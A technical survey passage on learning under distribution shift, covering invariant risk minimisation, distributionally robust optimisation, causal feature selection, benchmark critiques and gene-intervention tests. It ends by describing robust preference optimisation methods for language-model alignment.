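A spurious feature can also escape detection when the data come from too few environments. Suppose that at hospital A, the border of an X-ray is one unit brighter for sick patients, and the size of a printed label is unrelated to disease. At hospital B, the label is one unit larger for sick patients, and the border's brightness is unrelated to disease. The sum of brightness and label size is one unit higher for sick patients at both hospitals, so it looks as stable as a real symptom. Data from a hospital where neither measurement is related to disease would show that this relation is not stable.

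Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which each environment has its own relation between the label and $d$ spurious features, and the raw input is a linear function of all the features. They prove that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than $d$ environments. Otherwise, IRM relies on spurious features, and some predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower training risk than the best invariant one. With 100 spurious features, a developer would need at least 101 environments. The theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* also requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation, although two were often enough in that paper's experiments.

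Risk extrapolation is a related method that penalises differences in risk between environments:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e R_e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big[R_e(f)\big].$$

In the hospital example, putting weight $w$ on the marker adds $w^2a^2$ to the risk at a hospital whose analyser is off by $a$. Equalising the risk between that hospital and one with an accurate analyser therefore pushes $w$ towards zero, which gives the causal predictor.

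However, a stable relation does not guarantee a stable risk. Suppose both analysers are accurate, but the variance of severity at a given age is 1 at one hospital and 2 at the other. The two risks are $(1-w)^2+w^2$ and $2(1-w)^2+w^2$, which are equal only at $w=1$. Risk extrapolation with a large $\lambda$ would then put all the weight on the marker and none on age. Kamath and colleagues show that changes in risk can also cause IRM to select an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments. They also find that IRM is extremely fragile with finite samples, in which a truly invariant relation can look slightly different between environments.

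For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal solution to the penalised IRM problem can behave like the invariant predictor on almost all the training data and like an ordinarily trained one elsewhere. Its penalty stays low because the penalty depends only on what the predictor does where there are training data. If the spurious correlations reverse in a sufficiently different environment, the solution's accuracy falls almost to zero. Similar results hold for risk extrapolation and several other alternatives to IRM. The theorem does not show that training will find such a solution, and Kamath and colleagues note that the example uses environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise each one. Even so, a low penalty in training is not evidence that a flexible network has learned the stable relation.

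### Conditions for finding the best worst-case predictor

Christiansen and colleagues ask when the training distribution contains enough information to find a predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. This requires a single predictor to be optimal, or nearly so, under every causal model that fits the data. They prove that three conditions make this possible for interventions on the inputs.

The data must determine the causal relation throughout the range of the training inputs. A developer can sometimes ensure this with an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the inputs and is unrelated to the hidden factors. For example, if a charity gives food vouchers to randomly chosen patients, the resulting changes in diet are unrelated to poverty. Comparing patients with and without vouchers can then show how diet affects disease.

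The interventions must also have a predictable effect on how hidden factors influence the inputs. This requirement is met if every intervention leaves that influence unchanged, as a simple shift does, or if at least one removes it completely. The food programme that sets diet equal to poverty meets neither condition.

If the interventions move inputs outside the training range, the relation inside that range must determine the relation outside it, as it does for a straight line. This condition fails if the relation could be any continuous function. For any predictor a hospital trains on adults, some continuous function fits the adult data perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case risk for children exceed the best possible by any chosen amount.

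A limit on how steep the relation can be gives a guarantee that weakens with distance. Let $K$ be the steepest possible slope and $\delta$ the greatest distance from a new input to the nearest training input. If every intervention removes the influence of the hidden factors, a predictor that matches the causal relation on the training range, and obeys the same limit on slope, has a worst-case risk at most

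$$4\delta^2K^2$$

above the best achievable. Suppose the youngest patient in training was 18 and severity can change by at most 0.1 for each year of age. The bound is 0.04 for patients aged 17, but 5.76 for patients aged six. If the noise in severity has a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, the assurance is useful for the 17-year-olds and nearly worthless for the six-year-olds.

Anchor regression has the same problem if the relation between the anchor and the inputs can be any continuous curve, because an anchor value outside the training range may then move the inputs by an unknown amount.

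### Using a known causal diagram

A developer who has a causal diagram can use it to choose inputs without first collecting data from enough environments. Subbaswamy and Saria have developed such methods for medical prediction. The developer adds a marker node to the diagram for each mechanism that may change. A set of inputs is stable if the diagram implies that the outcome is independent of the marker nodes given those inputs.

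In the hospital example, this gives the same lists as the table for invariant causal prediction. The stable sets are { } and {age} if the analyser may change, and {age} and {age, marker} if the patients' ages may change. The developer can choose the stable set with the lowest training risk instead of keeping only the inputs common to all of them. If only the ages may change, the developer would use both inputs, with a risk of 0.5, whereas invariant causal prediction would return age alone, with a risk of 1. But this method relies on the diagram instead of tests to identify the stable sets, and a missing arrow can make an unstable set look stable.

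Sometimes the best choice is an unstable input that can do only limited damage. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, by Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, gives an example with two training environments and a new one. The error rates of the three classifiers it compares are as follows.

| Inputs used | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
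| Direct causes and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Direct causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The effect in the last row copies the outcome 90% of the time and the unstable feature the rest of the time. It is not a cause, and its relation to the outcome can change a little, but it does much better than the causal predictor in all three environments.

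To find out whether such an input is safe to use, Jalaldoust and colleagues calculate the highest risk that a classifier using it could have. The developer supplies a causal diagram and marks the mechanisms that may differ in the new environment. An algorithm then searches the causal models that agree with the diagram and reproduce the training data for the one in which the classifier does worst. This search is manageable when the variables take only a few values. For example, if a yes-or-no input has an arrow to a yes-or-no outcome, the outcome can respond in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the input, or the opposite. The algorithm then only has to find the probabilities of these responses that make the risk highest. For larger problems, neural networks represent the mechanisms and share parameters wherever the developer assumes that a mechanism stays the same.

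In the example, the classifier that used the unstable feature had a worst-case error of about 90%, compared with the 49% in the table. To find a better classifier, Jalaldoust and colleagues generate data from the worst causal model, add them to the training collection and retrain the classifier to minimise its maximum risk across the collection. They repeat this until the worst-case risk no longer exceeds the risk on the collected data. The procedure resembles adversarial training, except that the adversary changes causal mechanisms instead of pixels. In the example, the procedure selected the effect of the outcome as the feature to use, with a worst-case error of about 5%.

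### Planning for what the data leave open

Without a causal diagram, a developer can still prepare for every causal model that fits the data. Kostin and colleagues find that when inputs may shift in directions unseen in training, the best predictor ignores those inputs if the shifts could be large, but makes partial use of them if only smaller shifts are possible.

Suppose one such input has a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5 in the best predictor for the training data, and its unknown causal coefficient lies between $-1$ and 1. If a new shift can have a squared size of up to $q$, the worst-case risk for weight $b\ge0$ is, apart from a constant,

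$$(b-0.5)^2+q(1+b)^2 .$$

The best weight is 0.5 when $q=0$, 0.25 when $q=0.2$, and 0 once $q$ reaches 0.5. A hospital could use this calculation to decide whether to deploy the model now or first collect data from a place where the input has shifted.

### Creating environments from one dataset

Many developers have only one dataset and no record of which environment each example came from. Yang and colleagues propose a way to recover the causal predictor from such data by examining prediction errors. If disease severity equals a function of age plus independent noise, a predictor based on that function has the same average squared error whether it predicts mild or severe illness. If a predictor also uses an effect of the disease, its average squared error may vary with its predictions.

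The method treats all the patients with predictions below some threshold $s$ as a synthetic environment and compares the risk there with the overall risk. It does this for every threshold and combines the differences into a penalty:

$$T(g)=\int\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le s\}\big]-\mathbb{E}[r]\,P\big(g(X)\le s\big)\Big)^2\,dP_g(s).$$

Here $g$ is the predictor, $r=(Y-g(X))^2$ is its squared error, $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $P_g$ is the distribution of its predictions. The penalty $T(g)$ is zero exactly when the average squared error is the same at every predicted value. Training minimises the ordinary risk plus $\lambda T(g)$.

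The method identifies the causal predictor $g_0$ as $\lambda$ grows if two conditions hold. The additive-noise condition requires $Y=g_0(X)+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $g_0(X)$. The inputs may still include effects of the outcome, and hidden factors may influence inputs that $g_0$ does not use. The orthogonality condition requires every predictor with a zero penalty to be uncorrelated with $\varepsilon$. Without it, a non-causal predictor could have a zero penalty and a lower risk than $g_0$.

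The orthogonality condition fails in the hospital example when all the variables are normally distributed. The ordinary predictor, which gives age and the marker equal weight, has errors independent of both inputs, so its penalty is zero. No value of $\lambda$ therefore moves the method towards the causal predictor. A single dataset cannot show whether the condition holds. Yang and colleagues provide a statistical test for whether a predictor's error varies with its predictions, but passing it does not show that the predictor is causal.

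When the noise has a distinctive shape, the method can work well. In a linear simulation, Yang and colleagues used a noise distribution with two peaks. Ordinary training had a mean squared error of 2.86 on unshifted data and up to 13.86 when the effect's mechanism changed. The new method's error was about 4.0 in every case, almost the same as the true causal predictor's. The method did less well in a nonlinear simulation with a neural network. Under the strongest shift, the error was 5.01 for ordinary training and between 2.30 and 4.08 for the new method, depending on $\lambda$, compared with about 1 for the causal predictor. The largest values of $\lambda$ also moved the network further from the causal function than moderate values did.

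If the conditions fail, the penalty still protects against X-shifts that change how common each level of prediction is, but not against Y|X-shifts. When several environments are observed, Yang and colleagues apply the penalty within each one. This can replace the orthogonality condition if every non-causal predictor's errors vary with its predictions in at least one environment.

### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

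All methods that search for a stable relation between causes and outcome fail if that relation changes, as it would after a vaccination campaign. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows that a classifier can sometimes adapt by using an effect of the outcome, if the mechanism producing that effect has stayed the same.

Suppose that among 60-year-olds the marker averages 8 in patients with a disease and 4 in patients without it, and that these averages are the same at every hospital. If a new hospital finds an average of 5 among all its 60-year-olds, the proportion $p$ with the disease must satisfy

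$$8p+4(1-p)=5,$$

so $p$ is 25%. If the average falls to 4.4 after a vaccination campaign, $p$ is 10%. The hospital does not need to know how the vaccine works or have a single new diagnosis. The averages for sick and healthy patients come from the old, labelled data, and the overall average comes from unlabelled data at the new hospital.

With $L$ possible diagnoses, the method generally needs $L-1$ such effects, and their averages must differ enough between diagnoses for the equations to have a single solution. The hospital must also account for anything else that directly influences those effects. Goddard and Xiang suggest assuming a logistic model when there are many diagnoses but few stable effects. Their algorithm searches for effects whose relation to the outcome is the same across the training environments, but without diagnoses from the new hospital it cannot check that the relation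 still holds there. If the new hospital's analyser reads 0.4 units too high, the hospital will overestimate the proportion of sick 60-year-olds by ten percentage points.

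## Do these methods beat ordinary training on real shifts?

In most large comparisons, neither robust nor causal methods have reliably beaten well-tuned ordinary training on real shifts. Proofs that these methods work rely on assumptions that real shifts may not satisfy, so researchers train models on data from some places, periods or groups, called domains, and test them on others. In-domain accuracy is a model's accuracy on new examples from the training domains, and out-of-domain accuracy is its accuracy on domains that were not in its training data. Robust and causal methods have done better in some narrower tests, and researchers disagree about whether the large comparisons contain the kind of shift these methods are meant for.

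### Image benchmarks

Early papers on new methods were hard to compare because they used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing the final model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, built from seven image datasets, each with several domains. The paper compared nine algorithms under the same conditions, with three ways of choosing the final model. One of the algorithms was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a relation that is the same in every environment. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best results on every dataset.

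Later work has not overturned this early finding. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes a version of DomainBed with 14 algorithms and attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent testing rather than better algorithms.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. IRM, for example, has a penalty strength $\lambda$, and a developer with no data from the new domain cannot test which value works best there. A developer who instead picks the value with the highest in-domain accuracy will tend to choose a weak penalty, because a strong one makes the model give up features that help in the training domains. With a weak penalty, IRM differs little from ordinary training.

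### Robust optimisation on tabular data

The largest test of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) on tabular data is the expanded version of the study by Liu and colleagues, last revised in August 2025. It compares 45 methods in 90,000 configurations on the 172 pairs of distributions already mentioned. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and their performance varied greatly with the type of shift. The model class (such as a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees) and the method for choosing settings each affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

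The 2023 version gives more detail on the shifts. Most were between places. For example, a model learned to predict from Californian census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and then had to make the same prediction in Puerto Rico. To find out how much of a fall in performance comes from a Y|X-shift, Liu and colleagues compare the two populations on the kinds of records that are common in both. Let $S$ be a distribution concentrated on those records, and let $\ell_P(x)$ and $\ell_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on record $x$ in the training and target populations. The rise in risk is then

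$$R_Q-R_P=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q-\ell_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]\big).$$

The middle term compares the same records in both populations, so it measures the Y|X-shift. The outer terms measure the effect of a different mix of records. Among 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, the Y|X-shift was the main cause in at least 80%. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause these shifts. Missing variables are less of a problem for images, because an image usually contains what a person needs to label it.

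*Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of slides by Namkoong, who co-wrote the study, reports on 10,000 DRO models. Changing the ambiguity set helped with some outcomes but not others. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the American state where accuracy was lowest, which is close to what DRO is designed to protect.

One reason is that the worst-case distributions did not resemble any real state. Namkoong trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from DRO with a KL ball. On a task about public health insurance, the ensembles' accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but their accuracy across all the states fell a lot. The method therefore gave some of the protection it promises, but few developers would accept the loss in overall accuracy. When Namkoong limited the ambiguity set to shifts in a few variables, the results depended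 heavily on the choice of variables.

### Causal features on tabular data

Nobody knows the true causes of most outcomes in such datasets, so a test of causal predictors has to start from expert judgement. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used published research and a medical practitioner's advice to judge which features were causes.

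They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also includes those that may affect the outcome but could also be affected by it, and those whose effect is plausible but uncertain. Features that the outcome almost certainly affects, with no good case for the reverse, are anti-causal. In predicting diabetes, for example, sex, education, marital status and past smoking count as causal. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of both.

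For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of models, 42,000 in all. Models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy in and out of domain on all 16 tasks, within statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as those that used the strictly causal ones on every task, again within error.

Causal predictors generally did not lose less accuracy in a new domain, so stability is not a general reason to consider them safer. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less for models with all the features than for those with only the causal ones. The causal models had the smaller fall on one task, predicting deaths in hospital, but only because they predicted the more common outcome for every patient, which would be useless to a hospital.

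Anti-causal features were available in five tasks. On their own, they were nearly useless for prediction in the training domains, and on two tasks they predicted extremely poorly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks.

IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods search for relations that stay stable across training domains. On the eight tasks with enough domains to run them, none improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which also searches for stable relations, found causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. Another well-known causal discovery algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

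To check whether wrongly labelling features as causal or non-causal had affected the results, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing or adding single features, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. A smaller set beat the full set only in predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Every set that did better left out the skill the question tested, which is clearly a cause of the outcome.

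The strictly causal feature sets are also probably incomplete, which is harder to fix. In the hospital-deaths task, only five of the 7,491 features count as causal, and it is hard to believe that they include most of what determines whether a patient dies. On seven tasks, models with only the causal features often did little more than predict the more common outcome. These results are therefore better evidence about incomplete lists of causes than about a complete causal predictor. The arguably causal set is a fairer test, with 1,445 features in the hospital-deaths task. On 15 of the 16 tasks, models using it lost about as much accuracy as models using all the features, so choosing features by their causal role made accuracy almost no more stable.

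### Why the theory survives these results

Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory. The theorem that favours causal predictors assumes that the data include every direct cause, that the outcome's mechanism stays the same, and that the other variables may change without limit. Tables of survey answers and hospital records probably don't meet these conditions. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features performed better only when the shift was strong, as in the example of the blood marker.

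They also offer a simple reason why using every feature might work. If two domains differ only in how common each kind of record is, the best prediction for any record is the same in both. A flexible model that comes close to the best prediction in one domain will then do well in the other, and leaving features out can only hurt. This is more likely when performance is measured by accuracy, because a moderate change in probability can leave the best answer unchanged. For example, if the chance that a certain kind of patient returns to hospital falls from 70% to 60%, "yes" is still the best answer.

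Liu and colleagues found Y|X-shifts to be the main problem, but they found them mostly between places, so their result need not conflict with this explanation. When they divided standard datasets by sex and race, a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself. One of those datasets, an American health survey, is also the source of Nastl and Hardt's diabetes task, which uses race to define the domains.

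When the relation between inputs and outcome changes, the reason may be an unrecorded cause, such as something that affects income and differs between California and Puerto Rico. A predictor based on the recorded causes can then be wrong too. Causal predictors therefore had little room to improve on ordinary training under either kind of shift. Under the X-shifts, a good ordinary model was already close to the best, and under many of the Y|X-shifts, the causal relation itself had probably changed.

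### When the groups are known

DRO has done much better when developers could name the groups that needed protection. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on bird photographs and celebrity portraits, and its accuracy on the worst group was far higher than that of ordinary training. Namkoong similarly says in the slides that DRO algorithms are useful when a few terms can describe the real shift, as with fairness across demographic groups.

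These results are compatible with the failures on census data. Sagawa and colleagues tested the model on the same groups it had trained on, so the worst case in training matched the test. The background in the bird photographs was also a spurious feature strong enough to seriously reduce accuracy. By contrast, a developer who moves a model from California to Puerto Rico has no labelled group of Puerto Ricans in the training data.

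### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Defenders of causal methods can reply that the benchmarks test for the wrong thing. The dispute starts from a pattern in how accuracy changes between domains. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reported that when models are plotted by in-domain accuracy on one axis and out-of-domain accuracy on the other, the points often lie close to a rising line. The pattern held for many kinds of model and several kinds of shift, including satellite images from new places and times and wildlife photographs from new locations. All the models lost accuracy under these shifts, but the models that did best in the training domain usually also did best outside it.

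This is surprising if spurious features are common. A model that relies more on a spurious feature should be more accurate in the training domain and less accurate elsewhere, so at least some of the points should fall along a declining line. Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious features are rare in practice.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes instead that the benchmarks lack shifts that would make spurious features harmful. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.), states that in a good test, the relation between the spurious feature and the outcome must reverse in the new domain or become weak enough compared with the noise.

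The coloured digits from the discussion of IRM show why a smaller change is not enough. In training, colour agrees with the label more often than shape, which agrees 75% of the time. If colour agrees 78% of the time in the test data, the relation has changed, but a model that uses only the colour shortcut is still right more often than one that uses only shape. The shape model does better only when colour agrees less than 75% of the time.

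A medical case has the same structure. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube in the image, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. If the test images come from another hospital that also X-rays treated patients, the tube remains a good clue and the model scores well. But it fails on undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need it.

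In the version of the argument for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. They found that most of the leading datasets still show it, which makes those datasets unsuitable for judging whether a method removes spurious features. They list the few that qualify and recommend building new benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already drawn a similar distinction for images, between shifts that bring in new kinds of input and shifts that change how a feature correlates with the label. It noted that most research had focused on datasets dominated by the first kind of shift.

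The argument is a sound criticism of what people infer from the benchmarks, because a method for removing harmful shortcuts cannot show an advantage where the shortcuts do no harm. But the argument does not establish that the method works where shortcuts do harm, or how often deployed systems encounter such shifts. If most real shifts resemble those in the existing benchmarks, ordinary training is still the right choice most of the time.

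A dataset can also lack accuracy on the line and still be a poor test. The next table shows seven of the shifts from the 2023 version of the tabular study. The last column gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the target data that a straight line based on accuracy in training explains. It is calculated across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each.

| Prediction task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share of the fall due to a changed relation | $R^2$ |
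|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

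The line is clear in the last two rows, where the mix of people changed, and weak in the first five, where the relation changed. (Liu and colleagues created the last shift themselves by resampling Californians.) On the first five shifts, in-domain accuracy was a poor guide to which model to deploy, but robust methods still had no consistent advantage. A missing cause can break the line as a spurious feature can, and removing spurious features does not supply it.

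### Failures hidden in an average

A benchmark may also contain harmful shifts that a single score hides. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such shifts with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for a test subset of a chosen size on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. To check that the subset was not just fitted to those models, they measured the correlation between in-domain accuracy and subset accuracy again on models left out of the search.

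For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they found on which accuracy has a correlation of $-0.3$ or lower with in-domain accuracy.

| Dataset | Out-of-domain test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
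| Objects from a new image collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole test set and $-0.60$ on the subset. A trend can reverse on three quarters of the data and still hold overall. For example, if a better model gains ten percentage points on a quarter of the images and loses two on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by one point.

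The subsets seem to have some medical or visual meaning. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged middle section of the chest and on those with conditions of the pleura (the membrane around the lungs). In the wildlife data, the optimiser tended to select infrared photos and photos of partly hidden animals, and to leave out daylight photos with the animal in the centre.

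Hard or mislabelled images do not explain the result. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets made of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. However, the optimiser needs the correct labels of the test data, so a developer cannot use it to find the vulnerable patients before deployment. A negative correlation also shows the direction of the trend but not its size, so the loss on a subset could be small. The existence of these subsets does not show that IRM or DRO would do any better on them, but it does show that a hospital choosing the X-ray model with the best average performance could be choosing a worse model for an identifiable group of patients.

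Model selection can hide the same problem. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) points out that where in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy conflict, a study that selects models by in-domain accuracy will miss those that do best out of domain. Nastl and Hardt followed common practice and selected each method's settings by in-domain accuracy. Their comparison of IRM with ordinary training may therefore understate how well IRM performs, for the reason given earlier about weak penalties. The comparison between sets of features is less affected, since it does not depend on the strength of a penalty.

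### Gene experiments

These methods can be tested on real interventions in biology, where laboratories suppress a chosen gene in living cells and measure how active the other genes become. Suppressing each gene creates an environment with one mechanism deliberately altered, much as in the theory.

Yang and colleagues used such data from human cells, following an earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues, who developed DRIG. The task was to predict the activity of one gene, EIF1, from that of nine others with a linear model. The training data had 11,485 untreated cells and 1,865 cells from ten interventions, each suppressing one of these ten genes. The test data came from 50 interventions on other genes.

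They compared ordinary least squares on the pooled data with anchor regression, DRIG and their own penalty. Anchor regression and DRIG use differences between environments, while the penalty creates synthetic environments from the model's predictions. The table shows each method's highest mean squared error across the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

| Interventions in the training data | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | New penalty | DRIG with new penalty |
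|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Every causal method had a lower worst-case error than least squares. With five interventions, DRIG's was 25% lower. The new penalty achieved nearly all its gain without any interventions, whereas DRIG needed several. In a separate comparison on the full training data, the combined method also had the lowest median error across the test environments, so its lower worst-case error did not come with a higher typical error.

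Two choices in the design favour the causal methods. The 50 test environments were those where least squares, fitted to untreated cells, had its largest errors. Yang and colleagues also gave each method the setting that minimised its worst-case error on the test data, while least squares had no setting to adjust. The figures therefore reflect the best setting for each method, not one a laboratory would have chosen in advance. When the training data contained no interventions, the strongest penalty tried was the best in every draw, and Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing a good penalty from the training data alone.

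Least squares also improved, from 1.113 to 0.821, simply because its training data included more interventions. This gain was larger than the gain from switching from least squares to DRIG when all ten interventions were available.

### Which problems suit these methods?

Causal methods probably did better on the gene data than on the census and hospital data because the problem was closer to the one these methods assume. The test interventions targeted different genes from those in training but were of the same kind, and none directly suppressed the gene that the model had to predict. Yang and colleagues also selected interventions strong enough to damage an ordinary model's predictions. Group DRO had a similar advantage on the bird photographs, where the training data contained every group in the test data and the background was a powerful shortcut.

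The changes in the training data must also be large enough to learn from. In one simulation by Yang and colleagues, the training environments only slightly disturbed an input that was an effect of the outcome, but the test reversed or greatly altered how that input arose. DRIG reduced the worst-case error only from 13.85 to 12.68, and anchor regression reduced it to 6.56. The true causal predictor's error was about 4.01.

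This evidence comes from few datasets, and the gene result comes from a single cell type and a single outcome. But it suggests three conditions for a developer to check before choosing a method. The first is that an input has a strong relation to the outcome that could reverse or disappear, as the chest tube's does. The second is that the training data include places or groups where that relation is already different. The third is that the data include the outcome's own causes, and that these will keep working in the same way. If all three hold, a causal or group-based method has a reasonable chance of beating ordinary training. Nastl and Hardt suggest one candidate, predicting hospital deaths when a hospital changes its information system, since such a change can alter the records without altering the patients.

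If the data leave out an important cause, collecting data on it may help more than any change of method. Liu and colleagues looked for the records on which models for California and Puerto Rico disagreed most, and found many college-educated people in management, business and education. Language matters in these jobs, but the original data did not include it. Adding a language variable raised the accuracy in Puerto Rico of a tree ensemble trained in California from 71.4% to 79.7%, and barely changed its accuracy in California. The drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1.

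## What have they achieved for language models and reward models?

In tests on language models, robust training has usually raised scores by a few percentage points when preferences or prompts changed, but not for every base model. Causal methods have made reward models much less sensitive to particular shortcuts, such as flattery. Most of this evidence comes from models with nine billion parameters or fewer, and researchers created many of the changes they tested.

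Preference training begins after a language model has learned to predict text. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a reward $r$ and the first answer is preferred with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is therefore preferred 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

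### What can shift in preference data

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which deployment can differ from training. Suppose a hospital trains an assistant on its patients' comparisons of answers. The mix of user groups changes if more of the users are elderly. The prompts change if winter brings more questions about flu. The preferences change if the same patients, asking the same questions, come to prefer short answers to thorough ones. A change in prompts is a covariate shift, while a change in preferences is a Y|X-shift, because the same pair of answers now gets a different verdict.

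For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, DPO computes a margin $m$ and a loss $\varphi(m)$:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],\qquad \varphi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives those under the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta=0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, the margin is $0.1\log4\approx0.14$ and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. Robust DPO instead minimises the highest expected value of $\varphi(m)$ over an ambiguity set of distributions of comparisons.

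*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops a KL version (KLDPO) and a Wasserstein version (WDPO) of robust DPO. TPO uses a set with three levels. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the same worst-case rule to RLHF rather than DPO, in a method called DRTO.

| Method | What can change in the worst case | Example of a change outside the set |
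|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | The weight of each recorded comparison | Prompts unlike any in the data |
| WDPO | The content of the comparisons, within an average distance | A shift larger than that distance |
| DRTO | The weight of each segment of the answers in a training batch | Users with different preferences |
| TPO | The mix of groups, the numerical representation of each prompt, and a share of the preference labels | New pairs of answers |

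The last gap is that Jian and Yang hold the pairs of answers fixed, because the dataset contains no others. But preference training changes what the model writes, so the deployed assistant may give answers unlike any that people compared.

### Robust preference optimisation

Xu and colleagues' two methods, KLDPO and WDPO, both approximate the worst case. KLDPO gives each comparison a weight that grows exponentially with its loss, as other KL-based training does, and a fixed setting controls how sharply the weights differ. In one experiment, a comparison got about 55 times the weight of another whose loss was only 0.02 lower. WDPO adds a penalty when small changes to a comparison would greatly alter the loss. The theorem that justifies this penalty assumes a radius that shrinks as data accumulate, so the justification suits sampling error better than a lasting change in users' preferences.

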